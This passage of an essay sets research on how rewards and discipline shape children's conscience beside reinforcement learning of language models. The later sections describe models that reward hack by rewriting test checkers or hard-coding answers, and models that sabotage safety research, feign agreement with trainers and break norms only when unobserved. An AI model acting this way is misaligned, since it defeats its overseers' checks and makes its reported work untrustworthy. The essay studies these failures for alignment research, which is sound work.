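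This result follows partly from the definitions, since coders classed obedience as situational if the child needed prompting, and such obedience would be expected to lapse when nobody was there to prompt. The links over time are more informative. Committed compliance at 22 months correlated with leaving the toys alone at 33 months (r = 0.37), which corresponds to about 14% of the variation between children.

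Children's willingness to comply did not carry over much from one situation to another. After 14 months, children who gladly left the shelf alone were no more likely than others to tidy gladly. Children who complied willingly with their mothers at 33 months were also more cooperative with the experimenter, but the correlation was only 0.23. Judged by their behavior in new situations, most of these children had learned particular rules rather than a general respect for their mothers' wishes.

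Temperament also mattered. Fearful children and those with more self-control were more likely to obey willingly when told not to touch the toys, so some of what looks like an internalized rule may be caution. In separate work published in 1997, Kochanska found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers, while a secure relationship with the mother was the better predictor in fearless ones. A gentle reprimand may not worry a fearless child enough for her to take much notice, but she may still want to please someone she is close to.

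### Affection as a reward

None of these mothers used rewards as part of the study. Research on parental conditional regard comes closer to testing the effect of rewards. Parents who practice conditional regard show a child more affection when she does what they want, or less when she doesn't. Ordinary praise is different, because a father can say "That was kind" to a girl who knows he would love her just as much if she had kept the truck. Researchers measure conditional regard by asking children, often after they have grown up, whether their parents' affection depended on what they did.

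Assor, Roth and Deci asked 110 university students about four areas of their childhood: controlling their emotions, being kind, schoolwork and sport. In one item, the researchers asked whether the students' mothers would show them "more affection or approval than she usually did" if they were helpful and considerate.

Students who remembered their parents' affection depending more on their being kind felt a stronger inner compulsion to be considerate (correlations of 0.53 for mothers and 0.38 for fathers). They also said they behaved helpfully a little more often (0.16 and 0.15). They resented their mothers more (0.36), but the correlation with resentment of fathers (0.13) could be due to chance. On these figures, rewarding kindness with love goes with slightly more kindness and considerably more pressure on the child, a result self-determination theorists would call introjection.

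When Assor and colleagues held inner compulsion constant, students who remembered conditional affection were less helpful than others. The researchers suggest that conditional affection had undermined more autonomous reasons for helping, but their other results give little support to this. Conditional affection for kindness had almost no correlation with a sense of choice about being kind (0.00 for mothers and −0.07 for fathers).

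Conditional affection from parents may also influence why people help others. In *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard*, Roth (2008) found that students who remembered such affection tended to help for self-oriented reasons, such as feeling better about themselves. Students whose parents had supported their autonomy were more inclined to help for the other person's sake.

These questionnaires mostly combined giving extra affection with taking it away, and only the first is a reward. In *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard*, Roth, Assor and colleagues measured the two separately in two studies of Israeli ninth-graders. Withdrawing affection predicted resentment, and giving extra affection predicted inner compulsion.

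Haines and Schutte (2022), in *Parental conditional regard*, combined 31 samples with 11,404 participants. The table gives their average correlations.

| Outcome | Giving extra affection | Withdrawing affection |
|---|---|---|
| Acting from inner pressure | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Self-esteem that depends on meeting standards | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| Closeness to parents and others | −0.22 | −0.27 |

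Extra affection therefore seems less harmful than withdrawn affection, at least for mood, but it is more strongly linked to inner pressure. Conditional affection was most strongly correlated with inner pressure when it depended on the child's kindness (0.40). Its link with poorer relationships was weakest in that area (−0.11) and not statistically significant. That figure comes from only four estimates, but it suggests that resentment is a less certain result when parents reward kindness than when they reward good grades.

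The meta-analysis doesn't show that praising a child does harm, because the questionnaires measure whether affection felt conditional. Its four outcomes also don't include what people do when nobody is watching.

### Penalties that fit the offense

Explanations often fail to stop misbehavior on the spot, so parents combine them with penalties. A logical consequence is a penalty that addresses the problem the child caused. For example, if a boy keeps using up the family's mobile data, his parents could cap his use. Banning him from seeing his friends would be a "mild punishment", the researchers' term for a penalty that relies only on being unpleasant.

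Robichaud, Mageau and Soenens (2020), in *The role of logical consequences in adolescents' cognitive precursors of compliance*, compared logical consequences with mild punishments by showing comic strips to 214 adolescents aged 14 to 18. In one story, a teenager keeps watching a frightening show in front of younger siblings. In the other, a teenager plays video games instead of washing the dishes. The mother bans either television or a visit to a friend. The television ban is the logical consequence in the first story and the mild punishment in the second, and the ban on the visit is the reverse. Differences between the two bans therefore can't explain the overall results.

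The adolescents rated each response from 1 to 5. The last two columns cover only those aged 14 and 15.

| Mother's response | Would prevent a repeat | Acceptable | "I'd obey because the rule matters" | "I'd obey to keep my privileges" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets it go | 1.36 | 2.01 | 2.68 | 2.34 |
| Explains again | 2.65 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 2.62 |
| Logical consequence | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.28 | 3.31 |
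| Mild punishment | 3.47 | 3.36 | 3.02 | 3.50 |

Adolescents expected both penalties to work about equally well, but found the logical consequence more acceptable, which should help with Grusec and Goodnow's second step. Younger adolescents also expected the logical consequence to make belief in the rule a stronger reason to follow it, relative to fear of losing privileges, than the other penalty would. They expected explanation alone to shift the balance further toward belief. Older adolescents expected about the same balance whatever the mother did.

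The advantage was small and inconsistent. In the television story, adolescents thought the mild punishment would work better and was just as acceptable. They were predicting their reactions to a fictional mother, and the researchers did not observe their actual behavior. Robichaud and Mageau (2020) found that adolescents who considered the matter their own business liked logical consequences less and preferred an explanation.

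In *Should Parents Combine Reasoning with Firm Control to Nurture Adolescent Socialization?*, Robichaud, Mageau and colleagues (2024) studied 437 adolescents in Montreal and 65 in Ghent. When parents tended to use logical consequences, adolescents whose parents explained more tended to obey more willingly. This link was weaker or absent when parents tended to use unrelated punishments, such as taking away a phone because a child hadn't showered. The data came mostly from the adolescents' own accounts, and teenagers who get on well with their parents may be more inclined to see their penalties as logical.

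### Cause and effect in families

Forceful discipline may make toddlers defiant, but defiance can also provoke force, even from patient mothers. In 1986, Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney had mothers spend time with their own sons and with other women's sons, some of whom had serious conduct problems. Mothers gave the boys with conduct problems more commands and negative responses than they gave the other boys, whether or not their own sons had such problems, so the boys' behavior was evidently affecting the mothers'.

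Parents also pass on genes, so a hot-tempered father may both hit his son and pass on his temper. Hitting and the son's aggression would then go together even if neither caused the other. Haines and Schutte acknowledge that inherited tendencies could explain part of the link between conditional regard and depression, and that a depressed child may change how her parents treat her.

Memory can also create links, since a student who is angry with her mother may remember her mother's affection as more conditional than it was. Assor and colleagues spread their questionnaires over two sessions, two or three weeks apart, but the same students described both their parents and themselves. The ninth-grade studies used more than one informant, which makes it less likely that one person's mood explains all the results.

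Findings from one community also may not hold elsewhere. In Kochanska's study, 97% of the mothers were White, and all had volunteered. In a study published in 2005, Jennifer Lansford and colleagues interviewed mothers and children in six countries. Physical discipline was associated with more aggression and anxiety in children, but less strongly where people considered it normal. One explanation, based on Grusec and Goodnow's account, is that a child may be more willing to accept a punishment that all her friends also get.

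Adoption studies can separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing because adoptive parents and children are usually unrelated. Thomas O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1998 that adoptive parents were harsher with children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behavior. The children had presumably inherited traits that provoked this treatment, but these traits explained only part of the link between harsh parenting and behavior problems.

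In a 2004 British study of 1,116 pairs of twins, Sara Jaffee and colleagues found that children's genes partly influenced how much physical punishment they received, and that largely the same genes influenced their antisocial behavior. They found no such genetic influence on serious maltreatment, which seemed to depend on the adults.

Comparing children within a family also removes many differences between homes. Eradus, Leijten and colleagues reviewed such comparisons in *Parental Differential Warmth, Hostility, and Sibling Differences* and found that siblings whose parents treat them differently tend to differ in behavior too. Ordinary siblings also differ genetically, which might explain some of this. Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied several hundred pairs of identical twins, who share their genes, and found that the twin whose mother spoke of him or her more negatively and less warmly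 at age five was more antisocial at seven, even after accounting for earlier behavior. Genes can't explain that difference, although something else that happened to only one twin might.

Randomized trials test parents' influence more directly, and the trials of parent training already show that changing what parents do can change how children behave. A Dutch program closer to Hoffman's ideas films parents at home and coaches them to explain rules and show sympathy for a frustrated child. In a 2006 trial with 237 families of unruly young children, it made mothers' discipline more sensitive, but reduced overactive behavior only in families under more strain. In a British trial of the program with 300 families, published in 2021, behavior problems fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. The coaches also taught parents to praise their children and read their signals, so the trials can't show how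 much of the benefit came from explaining.

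## Whether findings about children apply to machine training

Whether the evidence about children applies to a language model trained by reinforcement learning depends first on what the training algorithm changes in the model. The algorithm changes the model in response to a score, whereas a mother who explains a rule can hope that her child will understand it, trust her and accept it.

### What a single reward changes

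Many developers use a policy-gradient method. In the simplest version, the algorithm changes the model after each scored act by this rule:

new θ = old θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

- **θ** (theta) stands for the model's internal numbers, called parameters.
- **s** is the situation, such as the conversation so far.
- **a** is what the model did, such as the answer it gave.
- **π(a | s)** is the probability of that act in that situation under the old parameters.
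- **R** is the score.
- **α** (alpha) sets how large each change is.
- **∇ log π(a | s)** is the gradient. For each parameter, it measures how much a small increase would raise the logarithm of the act's probability.

A positive score makes the act more likely, and the parameters with the most influence on the act change the most. Developers usually subtract an average score from R first, so that acts with below-average scores become less likely, and they combine the changes from many attempts. The rule has no term for the reason behind the act.

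Take a toy model with only two parameters, H and G. H is the strength of a route that amounts to "help because it helps", and G is the strength of "help because it is graded". The probability that the model helps is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = H × N + G × L − 2

N is 1 if someone needs help, L is 1 if the situation looks graded, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose H and G both start at 1, helping scores 1, not helping scores 0, and α is 1. In training, someone always needs help and the situation always looks graded, so z is 0 and the model helps half the time. When it helps, the rule raises H by (1 − p) × N and G by (1 − p) × L. Both increases are 0.5, so H and G each rise from 1 to 1.5, although either route might have been the "real" reason for the act.

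After ten rewarded acts, H and G are both about 2.5, and the model helps 95% of the time. The table compares it with two other models that start with different strengths and receive the same ten rewards.

| H and G at the start | H and G after training | Helps when it looks graded | Helps when it looks ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 50%, then 95% | 50%, then 82% |
| 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 50%, then 95% | 27%, then 62% |
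| 0 and 2 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 50%, then 95% | 12%, then 38% |

The trainers would see identical records for all three models. The models also help more in situations that look ungraded than they did before training, so they have learned something from the reward that carries over. How much they help in those situations depends on what they were like before training.

To separate the two routes, trainers need situations where someone needs help but nothing suggests grading, and situations that look graded but where nobody needs help. In the first kind, the trainers score the model secretly. L is then 0, so a reward strengthens only H. For the third model, a single rewarded act of helping would raise helping in such situations from 38% to 53%. In the second kind, if the model pretends to help and the trainers give that a negative score, G falls and H stays the same. If they mistake the pretense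 for real help and reward it, G grows.

Real models have billions of parameters, and none has a label such as "because it is graded". Trainers also have to make the secretly scored cases look like ordinary use. If the model can distinguish the two, L is 1 again and the reward strengthens both routes.

### The conditions for overjustification

In the experiments on overjustification, promised rewards did most harm when children already liked the activity and researchers measured their interest after the rewards had stopped. Self-perception theory adds that the children must have explained their own behavior to themselves. Model training meets some of these conditions, but only partly. (In the research that Scott Emmons discusses in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), "overjustification" means something else, namely a system sacrificing real performance to convince a human evaluator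 that it is doing well.)

A language model has something like prior interest. Before any reinforcement learning, it has been trained on a great deal of text by and about helpful people, and it will often continue a conversation helpfully. Developers can count how often it helps in ungraded settings before and after reinforcement learning, even if they don't know whether it can enjoy helping. Overjustification would make it help less often in those settings.

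The basic rule gives no reason to expect rewards to reduce H, since a positive score either raises H or leaves it unchanged. Rewards can, however, raise H by less when G is already high. If G starts at 4 and H at 1, the toy model already helps 95% of the time when it looks graded, which leaves little for the helping route to learn. Ten rewards then raise H by only about 0.35, compared with 1.5 in the table. This resembles the idea that a reward can be enough to explain an act, but here H grows less instead of falling. Real training is more complicated, so rewards could still weaken an existing tendency to help.

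The children who lost interest in the markers knew about the award beforehand. A model may also have information about its scoring, because its training text describes how developers train such systems, and a prompt may mention graders. Researchers could approximate the Good Player experiment by training two copies of a model with the same scores and mentioning the scoring to only one. In the toy version, L is always 0 for the copy that is told nothing, so all of its learning goes into H.

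The update rule doesn't require the learner to explain its behavior. But many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward applies to this text as well as the answer. If a model writes "the grader will like this" and then gives a high-scoring answer, the reward makes both the sentence and the answer more likely, even if the sentence isn't the true explanation for the answer. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that an unwanted behavior is acceptable there, also depends on the idea that the stated reason for an act can affect what the model learns from it.

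The comparison fits worst when rewards are withdrawn. When a teacher puts the stickers away, the girl keeps learning, and she can learn that sharing no longer earns them. Once developers release a model with fixed parameters, R has no further effect on it. The model doesn't undergo extinction, so given the same input it will behave the same way a year later. A deployed model that stays helpful for months therefore hasn't shown persistence in the sense that a child would. The nearest equivalent test is to remove signs that the model is being graded and see whether its behavior changes. If developers resume training with different rewards, the behavior can still fade.

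### Do trained systems seek reward?

A system that helps when a situation looks graded may not be pursuing the score. A system pursuing the score would take it without helping if it could. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not generally produce systems whose main aim is reward.

In Turner's example, a machine puts trash in a bin and a person presses a button to reward it. As the machine works, its network is processing information about trash, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens the computations that find trash and put it away. Suppose the machine later learns how the button works. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, because no computation about pressing it has ever been rewarded. Like people who avoid cocaine, the machine might even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would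 train the machine to seek button presses and leave the trash on the floor.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue it, since evolution selected for reproductive success and did not produce people who pursue that above everything else. Training also selects for whatever coincides with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

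Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and suspects that most diners would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods like the policy gradient above, which don't plan ahead using a model of the world. Turner also says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways the essay did not cover.

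Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in a comment on the essay. A system that understands its situation well can choose whatever it expects to score highly, and Christiano expects this to earn higher scores than trying to complete the task, because scores are never a perfect measure of the task. Suppose graders prefer a confident guess to an honest "I don't know" on 5 of every 100 questions. A policy that aims to please the graders then scores 100, compared with 95 for one that aims at honesty. Such a difference can matter over a long training run. Christiano also thought people were weak evidence about machine training, since human brains seem to do much besides learning from reward.

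Turner answered that training can strengthen only what a system actually does, and that a capable system may avoid experiences that would change its goals. For example, a system that had learned to collect raspberries worth 1 point might avoid a blueberry worth 100, because eating it would make the system seek blueberries. Another reader doubted this, arguing that a system able to foresee the change would also foresee the 100 points.

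Christiano's objection seems the stronger one for language models. Their training text is full of exams, graders and people who tell others what they want to hear, so a model can already choose answers by predicting what a grader will like, and the training algorithm can strengthen that tendency. This is better evidence that models tend to please graders than that they want the reward score itself. Turner's argument still shows that we can't conclude a model wants reward just because we rewarded it, just as we can't assume that every child with a sticker chart shares to get stickers.

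### Rewards as messages

A child can also learn from a sticker what her teacher wants. A boy who gets candy for using the toilet might conclude that using it is a good way to get candy, or that it is the right thing to do. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which of these lessons people intend when they give rewards.

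In one experiment, online participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. In each clip, a dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). The experiment tested whether a dog that only wanted rewards could exploit these responses. If a step toward the house gets 1 point and a step back gets −0.5, a dog that walks back and forth ten times collects 5 points without ever going in. Participants who thought of rewards as incentives would want to avoid rewarding this behavior, but those who used them to mean "right" and "wrong" might not notice the problem.

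Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one such loop. On average, a dog would have earned 1.20 points for walking up the path and back to the start through the garden. About 15 participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. The results hardly changed when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, or only praise and scolding.

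A follow-up tested whether people would remove the loops once a dog had learned the route. They trained one dog that improved over several days, and it could still gain 0.67 points from the loop after two days of perfect performance. When another dog was perfect for seven days, people gave smaller rewards for the intermediate steps but didn't stop giving them, and the total for the loop was no longer clearly above zero. In further experiments, the learners responded to feedback, and in one version they looked like preschool children. Ho and colleagues concluded from the whole series that people have a strong bias toward using rewards as messages.

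The participants were adults clicking on cartoons, and the experiments show how people give rewards, not how children interpret them. But if parents use stickers in the same way, studies of sticker charts are partly studies of communication. A girl who gets a sticker for sharing can infer that her teacher wants everyone to get a turn, or that her teacher thinks sharing is a chore. If she infers the first, she can apply the idea to crayons, though she has never had a sticker for sharing them.

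The policy-gradient rule has no step for inferring what the teacher meant by a score, and the score doesn't appear in the text a language model reads unless developers put it there. If graders reward each promising step to signal that the system is on the right track, they may therefore reward it for producing promising steps without ever finishing, which is a form of reward hacking. A model can learn about its developers' intentions from written instructions, but the score then affects only how closely the model follows them.

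### A learner that copies its caregiver's rewards

Children usually still follow some of what their parents taught them when their parents leave the room. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses a simulation to study what a learner would need to do the same. The learner moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and a green square. A simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points each time it reached the green square, and it lost 0.045 points for each step forward. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds.

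An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the green square. It was still learning, and moving now brought only penalties, so it unlearned what the caregiver had taught it. Operant theory would predict this unlearning, known as extinction.

Another learner had a second network that, while the caregiver was present, learned to predict her reward for any action in any situation. After she left, its predictions replaced her rewards, and the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. When learners that had trained with one obstacle faced five, those that kept learning from the predictions did better than those whose parameters had been frozen, and about as well as those that still received the real rewards.

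In a version about helping, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached the green square. A boulder always blocked the other player's way, and only the learner could move it. After the caregiver left, a learner with an internal copy went on helping in grids it had never seen, while a learner without one stopped.

The copy had to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the usual data, the learner earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less and less, because it had found loops that the faulty copy scored highly. Each doubling of the number of rewards the copy learned from cut its error about tenfold. With too little data, the learner followed a standard it had misunderstood, which closely parallels Grusec and Goodnow's point that a child must first perceive a parent's message accurately.

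The simulation shows that an internal copy can be enough to prevent extinction, but not that children have one. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the copy into the learner and gave it a single goal, with no temptation beyond avoiding the small penalty for moving. The learner's behavior outlasted the rewards and spread to new situations, so it passed versions of two tests of internalization. Leaving the learner alone did not test its honesty, because it had nothing to hide.

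They also point out a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. But developers normally use the reward model only to train the language model and don't need to build it into the finished product, so it is more like a substitute caregiver than a conscience. The released language model is closer to the simulation's frozen learner, which didn't unlearn anything but also couldn't adapt to five obstacles. A badly trained reward model can still cause the same failure as the undertrained copy, because the algorithm will find whatever the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

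### Approval and imitation

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, suggests that people are born with something that serves the same function as the internal copy, which he calls "approval reward". When someone we like or admire seems pleased with us, the brain produces a reward signal, and a fainter one when we only imagine that person's reaction. A girl alone in a room can feel proud of leaving half the biscuits for her brother because she can imagine what her mother would think.

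Byrnes contrasts the girl with a robot whose owner presses a reward button after noticing that it has followed a rule. The owner has to do this secretly, because a robot that understood the button would try to seize it. Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them, and to deceive its owner when that works better. The owner can reward only behavior they see, whereas the girl's approval reward responds to her own thoughts about what she is doing.

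On this account, praise works on children because they already care what certain people think of them, and a machine without that reaction would learn something else from the same praise. The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for the mechanism, which Byrnes attributes to groups of brain cells that nobody has yet identified. Approval reward also wouldn't guarantee what Grusec calls a value. A girl who shares because she imagines her mother's approval may be showing what Kelman called identification, and her standards could change when the people she admires change. If she mainly dreads disapproval, self-determination theorists would call her motive introjection.

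Readers of the essay raised the related worry that a clever machine could also learn to game an internal source of approval. One reader reported having gamed their own by replacing the people whose approval mattered with an imaginary person who approved of selfishness. Byrnes shares the concern and doesn't claim that approval reward would make a powerful AI safe.

Byrnes makes an exception for language models. They learn largely by imitating human writing, and people have approval reward, so the models behave to some extent as if they had it too. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists think the resemblance is fake or fragile. Byrnes believes that language models will not lead to AI with fully general abilities, and partly for that reason takes no side. Byrnes expects systems that learn mainly from reward to have no approval reward unless programmers build it in, and says that nobody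 yet knows how to do that.

In a 2026 essay, Gordon Worley put more weight on how people change as they grow up. Worley argued that parents first shape children from outside, with rewards and punishments, and that adults mostly keep themselves in line through fear, shame or guilt. At best, a person's own wishes come to match what others expect, and no correction is necessary. Worley thinks developers have reached only a weak form of the first stage, because their models have no motive to stay well behaved and don't feel bad when they fail.

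One reader replied that Worley had overstated the role of reward even in children. Small children learn by copying their parents and other people, not by trying out random behavior and keeping whatever adults reward. Much good teaching consists of showing a child how to do something, doing it together and then letting her try alone. Bandura's experiments support this reply. Another reader thought Worley's account began too late, because by the age of one a baby has spent months learning to get a caregiver to do things for it, by crying for food or raising its arms to be picked up.

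The point about imitation may be the more important one for language models, since they learn to predict human writing before anyone rewards them. In the toy example, the three models differ only because this stage gives them different starting values of H and G. But a toddler mostly copies a few people she loves, while a language model learns from millions of writers, including liars and flatterers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, also looks to parents and other caregivers for help with aligning AI, because they raise people who share their values and yet can revise or reject them. Developers who want a model to keep particular norms may not want to give it that ability.

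### Can a reward teach a norm, or only a price?

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward is the wrong tool for some norms, however skillfully developers use it. They set out their argument in seven premises, which in simplified form are:

1. Alignment training changes a policy only through the rewards it assigns to scored behavior.
2. A reward can instill a norm only as a cost of breaking it, and the policy weighs costs against gains.
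3. Training charges this cost only when the scoring process notices the violation.
4. Training also rewards finishing the task, and in some scored cases only an unnoticed violation will finish it.
5. Deployed agents act mostly unscored, can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, and may face bigger gains than they did in training.
6. For some norms, no gain to the task should justify a violation.
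7. Relying on an agent to keep such a norm requires evidence about what it does when nobody would notice, and nobody has that evidence.

They conclude from the first five that training favors a policy that complies only where it would get caught if it didn't. They conclude from the last two that developers should make the most serious violations impossible rather than rely on the agent's choices.

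Their example is an agent that negotiates by email and must never disclose private messages. A person who accepts this norm doesn't count the value of the deal as a reason to disclose. An agent that treats disclosure as a drawback to weigh against the deal will disclose if the deal is big enough. It would resemble the parents in Haifa who may have come to see the late-pickup fine as the price of extra time.

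An example with invented numbers shows how the selection works. Suppose the agent conducts 100 scored negotiations, and in ten of them it can close the deal only by forwarding a private message. Reviewers would notice the forwarding in six of those cases and miss it in four. A closed deal earns 1 point, and a noticed violation loses 5. An agent that never forwards a private message closes the other 90 deals and earns 90 points. An agent that forwards messages only in the four missed cases earns 94, so training favors it.

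The second agent's advantage depends on knowing when the reviewers are looking. If it misjudges one of the six watched cases, it closes that deal but incurs the penalty, and its total falls back to 90. With two mistakes, its total is 86. The discussion of *Models Don't Get Reward* includes the related caveat that training is less likely to select a policy if a slightly less competent version of it would score very badly. Honesty may therefore be the safer policy early in training, when a model's guesses about the reviewers are poor. Baum and colleagues expect these guesses to improve as models become more capable.

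The first premise is true partly by definition, because the paper defines alignment training as training that rewards or penalizes behavior. But developers also fine-tune models on examples, or on documents that explain the norms. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that this fine-tuning doesn't penalize violations, so the argument about prices doesn't apply to it. A model could therefore learn a norm this way before anyone rewards it for anything.

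This also weakens Baum and colleagues' answer to the objection that many developers give a model a list of written principles to follow. They reply that the list is only an input, because scored behavior alone determines how the model responds to it. But pretraining and fine-tuning on documents also affect that response, which leaves only the narrower claim that examples and documents contain no evidence about what the model will do when nobody would notice.

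The second premise is also stronger than the update rule supports. Trainers add a penalty to other numbers in their formula, but the trained model doesn't have to contain that number or weigh anything against it. After enough penalties, the email agent might stop producing disclosures, whatever the deal is worth, much as Turner's machine puts trash away without calculating its reward. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a real constraint could emerge inside a network. But they argue that nothing in the reward favors a constraint over a large penalty that can be outweighed, and that behavior in training can't show which of the two the network has learned.

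Much of the argument holds without the second premise. When reviewers miss a violation that helps an agent finish a task, the policy-gradient rule strengthens whatever produced the violation. Developers can reduce this pressure towards violations by also rewarding the agent for stopping and reporting that it can't finish the task honestly. And if two policies behave identically in every case that the trainers check, the trainers can't tell from those checks which policy they have.

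Kochanska faced a milder version of the same problem when she left children alone with forbidden toys, because a child who behaves well may suspect that her mother will find out. Developers have an advantage over her because they can run the same model through thousands of staged situations and examine its internal workings. Baum and colleagues reply that a model may recognize a staged situation, and that researchers usually check their methods for reading a model's internals against observed behavior, which brings back the same problem. A test in which a model misbehaves is therefore more informative than one in which it behaves well.

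One proposed safeguard for the email agent is a gate that holds any message to an unapproved recipient until a person reviews it. The gate works the same way whether the agent cares about privacy or only about not getting caught. But it can't stop the agent from paraphrasing a secret in a message to someone on the approved list. To prevent that, the developers would still have to depend partly on what the agent had learned.

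## Training experiments on language models

Researchers can investigate what an agent such as the email negotiator has learned by training a model on one kind of behavior and then observing it in a different setting. Many of these experiments teach models to cheat, because a program can count cheating exactly. If a model rewarded for cheating on programming exercises then misbehaves in unrelated ways, the rewards have changed more than its tendency to cheat on those exercises.

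### Rewards for cheating

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that had flawed automatic tests. The models learned to reward hack, or get high scores in ways the trainers did not intend. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that these models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and feigned agreement with their trainers' aims. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow lesson to general misconduct.

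MacDiarmid's team tried several remedies, and inoculation prompting was the most reliable. Models trained with it still learned to hack, but the hacking spread less to other behavior. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* notes that the inoculated models still became somewhat misaligned and kept hacking after training.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing in the answers the tests expected. By the end of training, the models that had discovered these tricks used them nearly every time.

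The researchers then averaged ten measures of misconduct. In one, the model plays a trading assistant that could fabricate evidence of a human manager breaking securities rules. The assistant's own program would expand if the firm caught one more manager doing so. Across five training runs, the hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose training prompts described hacking as "aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

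In another replication, Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Researchers have now seen misconduct spread in several models, but the effectiveness of inoculation seems to depend on conditions they have not fully worked out.

### A few bad examples before the rewards begin

In the toy model of helping, the same ten rewards had different effects because the models started with different tendencies. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real language models. In their game, a model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by making the checker approve anything. The researchers rewarded every pass, honest or not, and separately recorded which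 answers were right.

Two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before giving any rewards. About 1.2% of these answers, fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

After fine-tuning, both models still hardly ever cheated, so a safety test at that point would have found almost nothing wrong with either. Once the rewards began, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat on 96% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still didn't.

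The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen's answers that passed the visible tests, the share that another model judged to be cheating rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. Qwen wrote the expected answers into its code instead of rewriting the checker, so it had apparently learned something broader than a single way of cheating. But both settings involve passing tests in code, which makes them much more alike than programming and framing a colleague.

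Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen, and all brought cheating below 20%. The best was to remove the cheats from the examples before fine-tuning, after which Qwen solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Inoculation prompting also reduced cheating, but it hurt honest performance early in training, and that performance only partly recovered.

Penalties did better. An undetected cheat and an honest pass had both been worth 1 point, and the largest penalty cut the value of a cheat to 0.25. Cheating still earned more reward than failing honestly, but increasing the penalty lowered the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, although the researchers had applied no penalties there.

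### Inoculation without rewards

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, and both used fine-tuning on examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on other topics too. When the researchers instead put "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every training prompt and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

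They then tried the method on emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on computer code with hidden security flaws can make it express hostile views about humanity. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost entirely prevented this, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A placebo prompt, worded much like an effective one but without any mention of flaws, did not help.

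Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four unwanted behaviors, including cheating on programming tests and agreeing with users' wrong answers. In one experiment, Qwen-2-7B was trained only on solutions that cheated. Including an instruction in the training prompts to write code that worked only for the given test made the model cheat less once the instruction was removed. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In the experiment on agreement, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

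Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad example less surprising, so the algorithm changes the model less. Fine-tuning on an example changes a model much as a reward of 1 would, so the policy-gradient rule shows why this could happen. In the toy model, the size of the change was proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the act. If a model would cheat 5% of the time without an instruction to cheat and 90% of the time with one, a cheating example produces a change proportional to 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Some of that smaller change may also just make the model more likely to cheat when told to, which does no harm once the instruction is gone.

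Wichers and colleagues found some support for this account. In four of the five cases they examined, prompts that made the untrained model misbehave more also tended to protect it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case fits the account poorly, because none of the prompts made the untrained Qwen model cheat, yet they still protected it.

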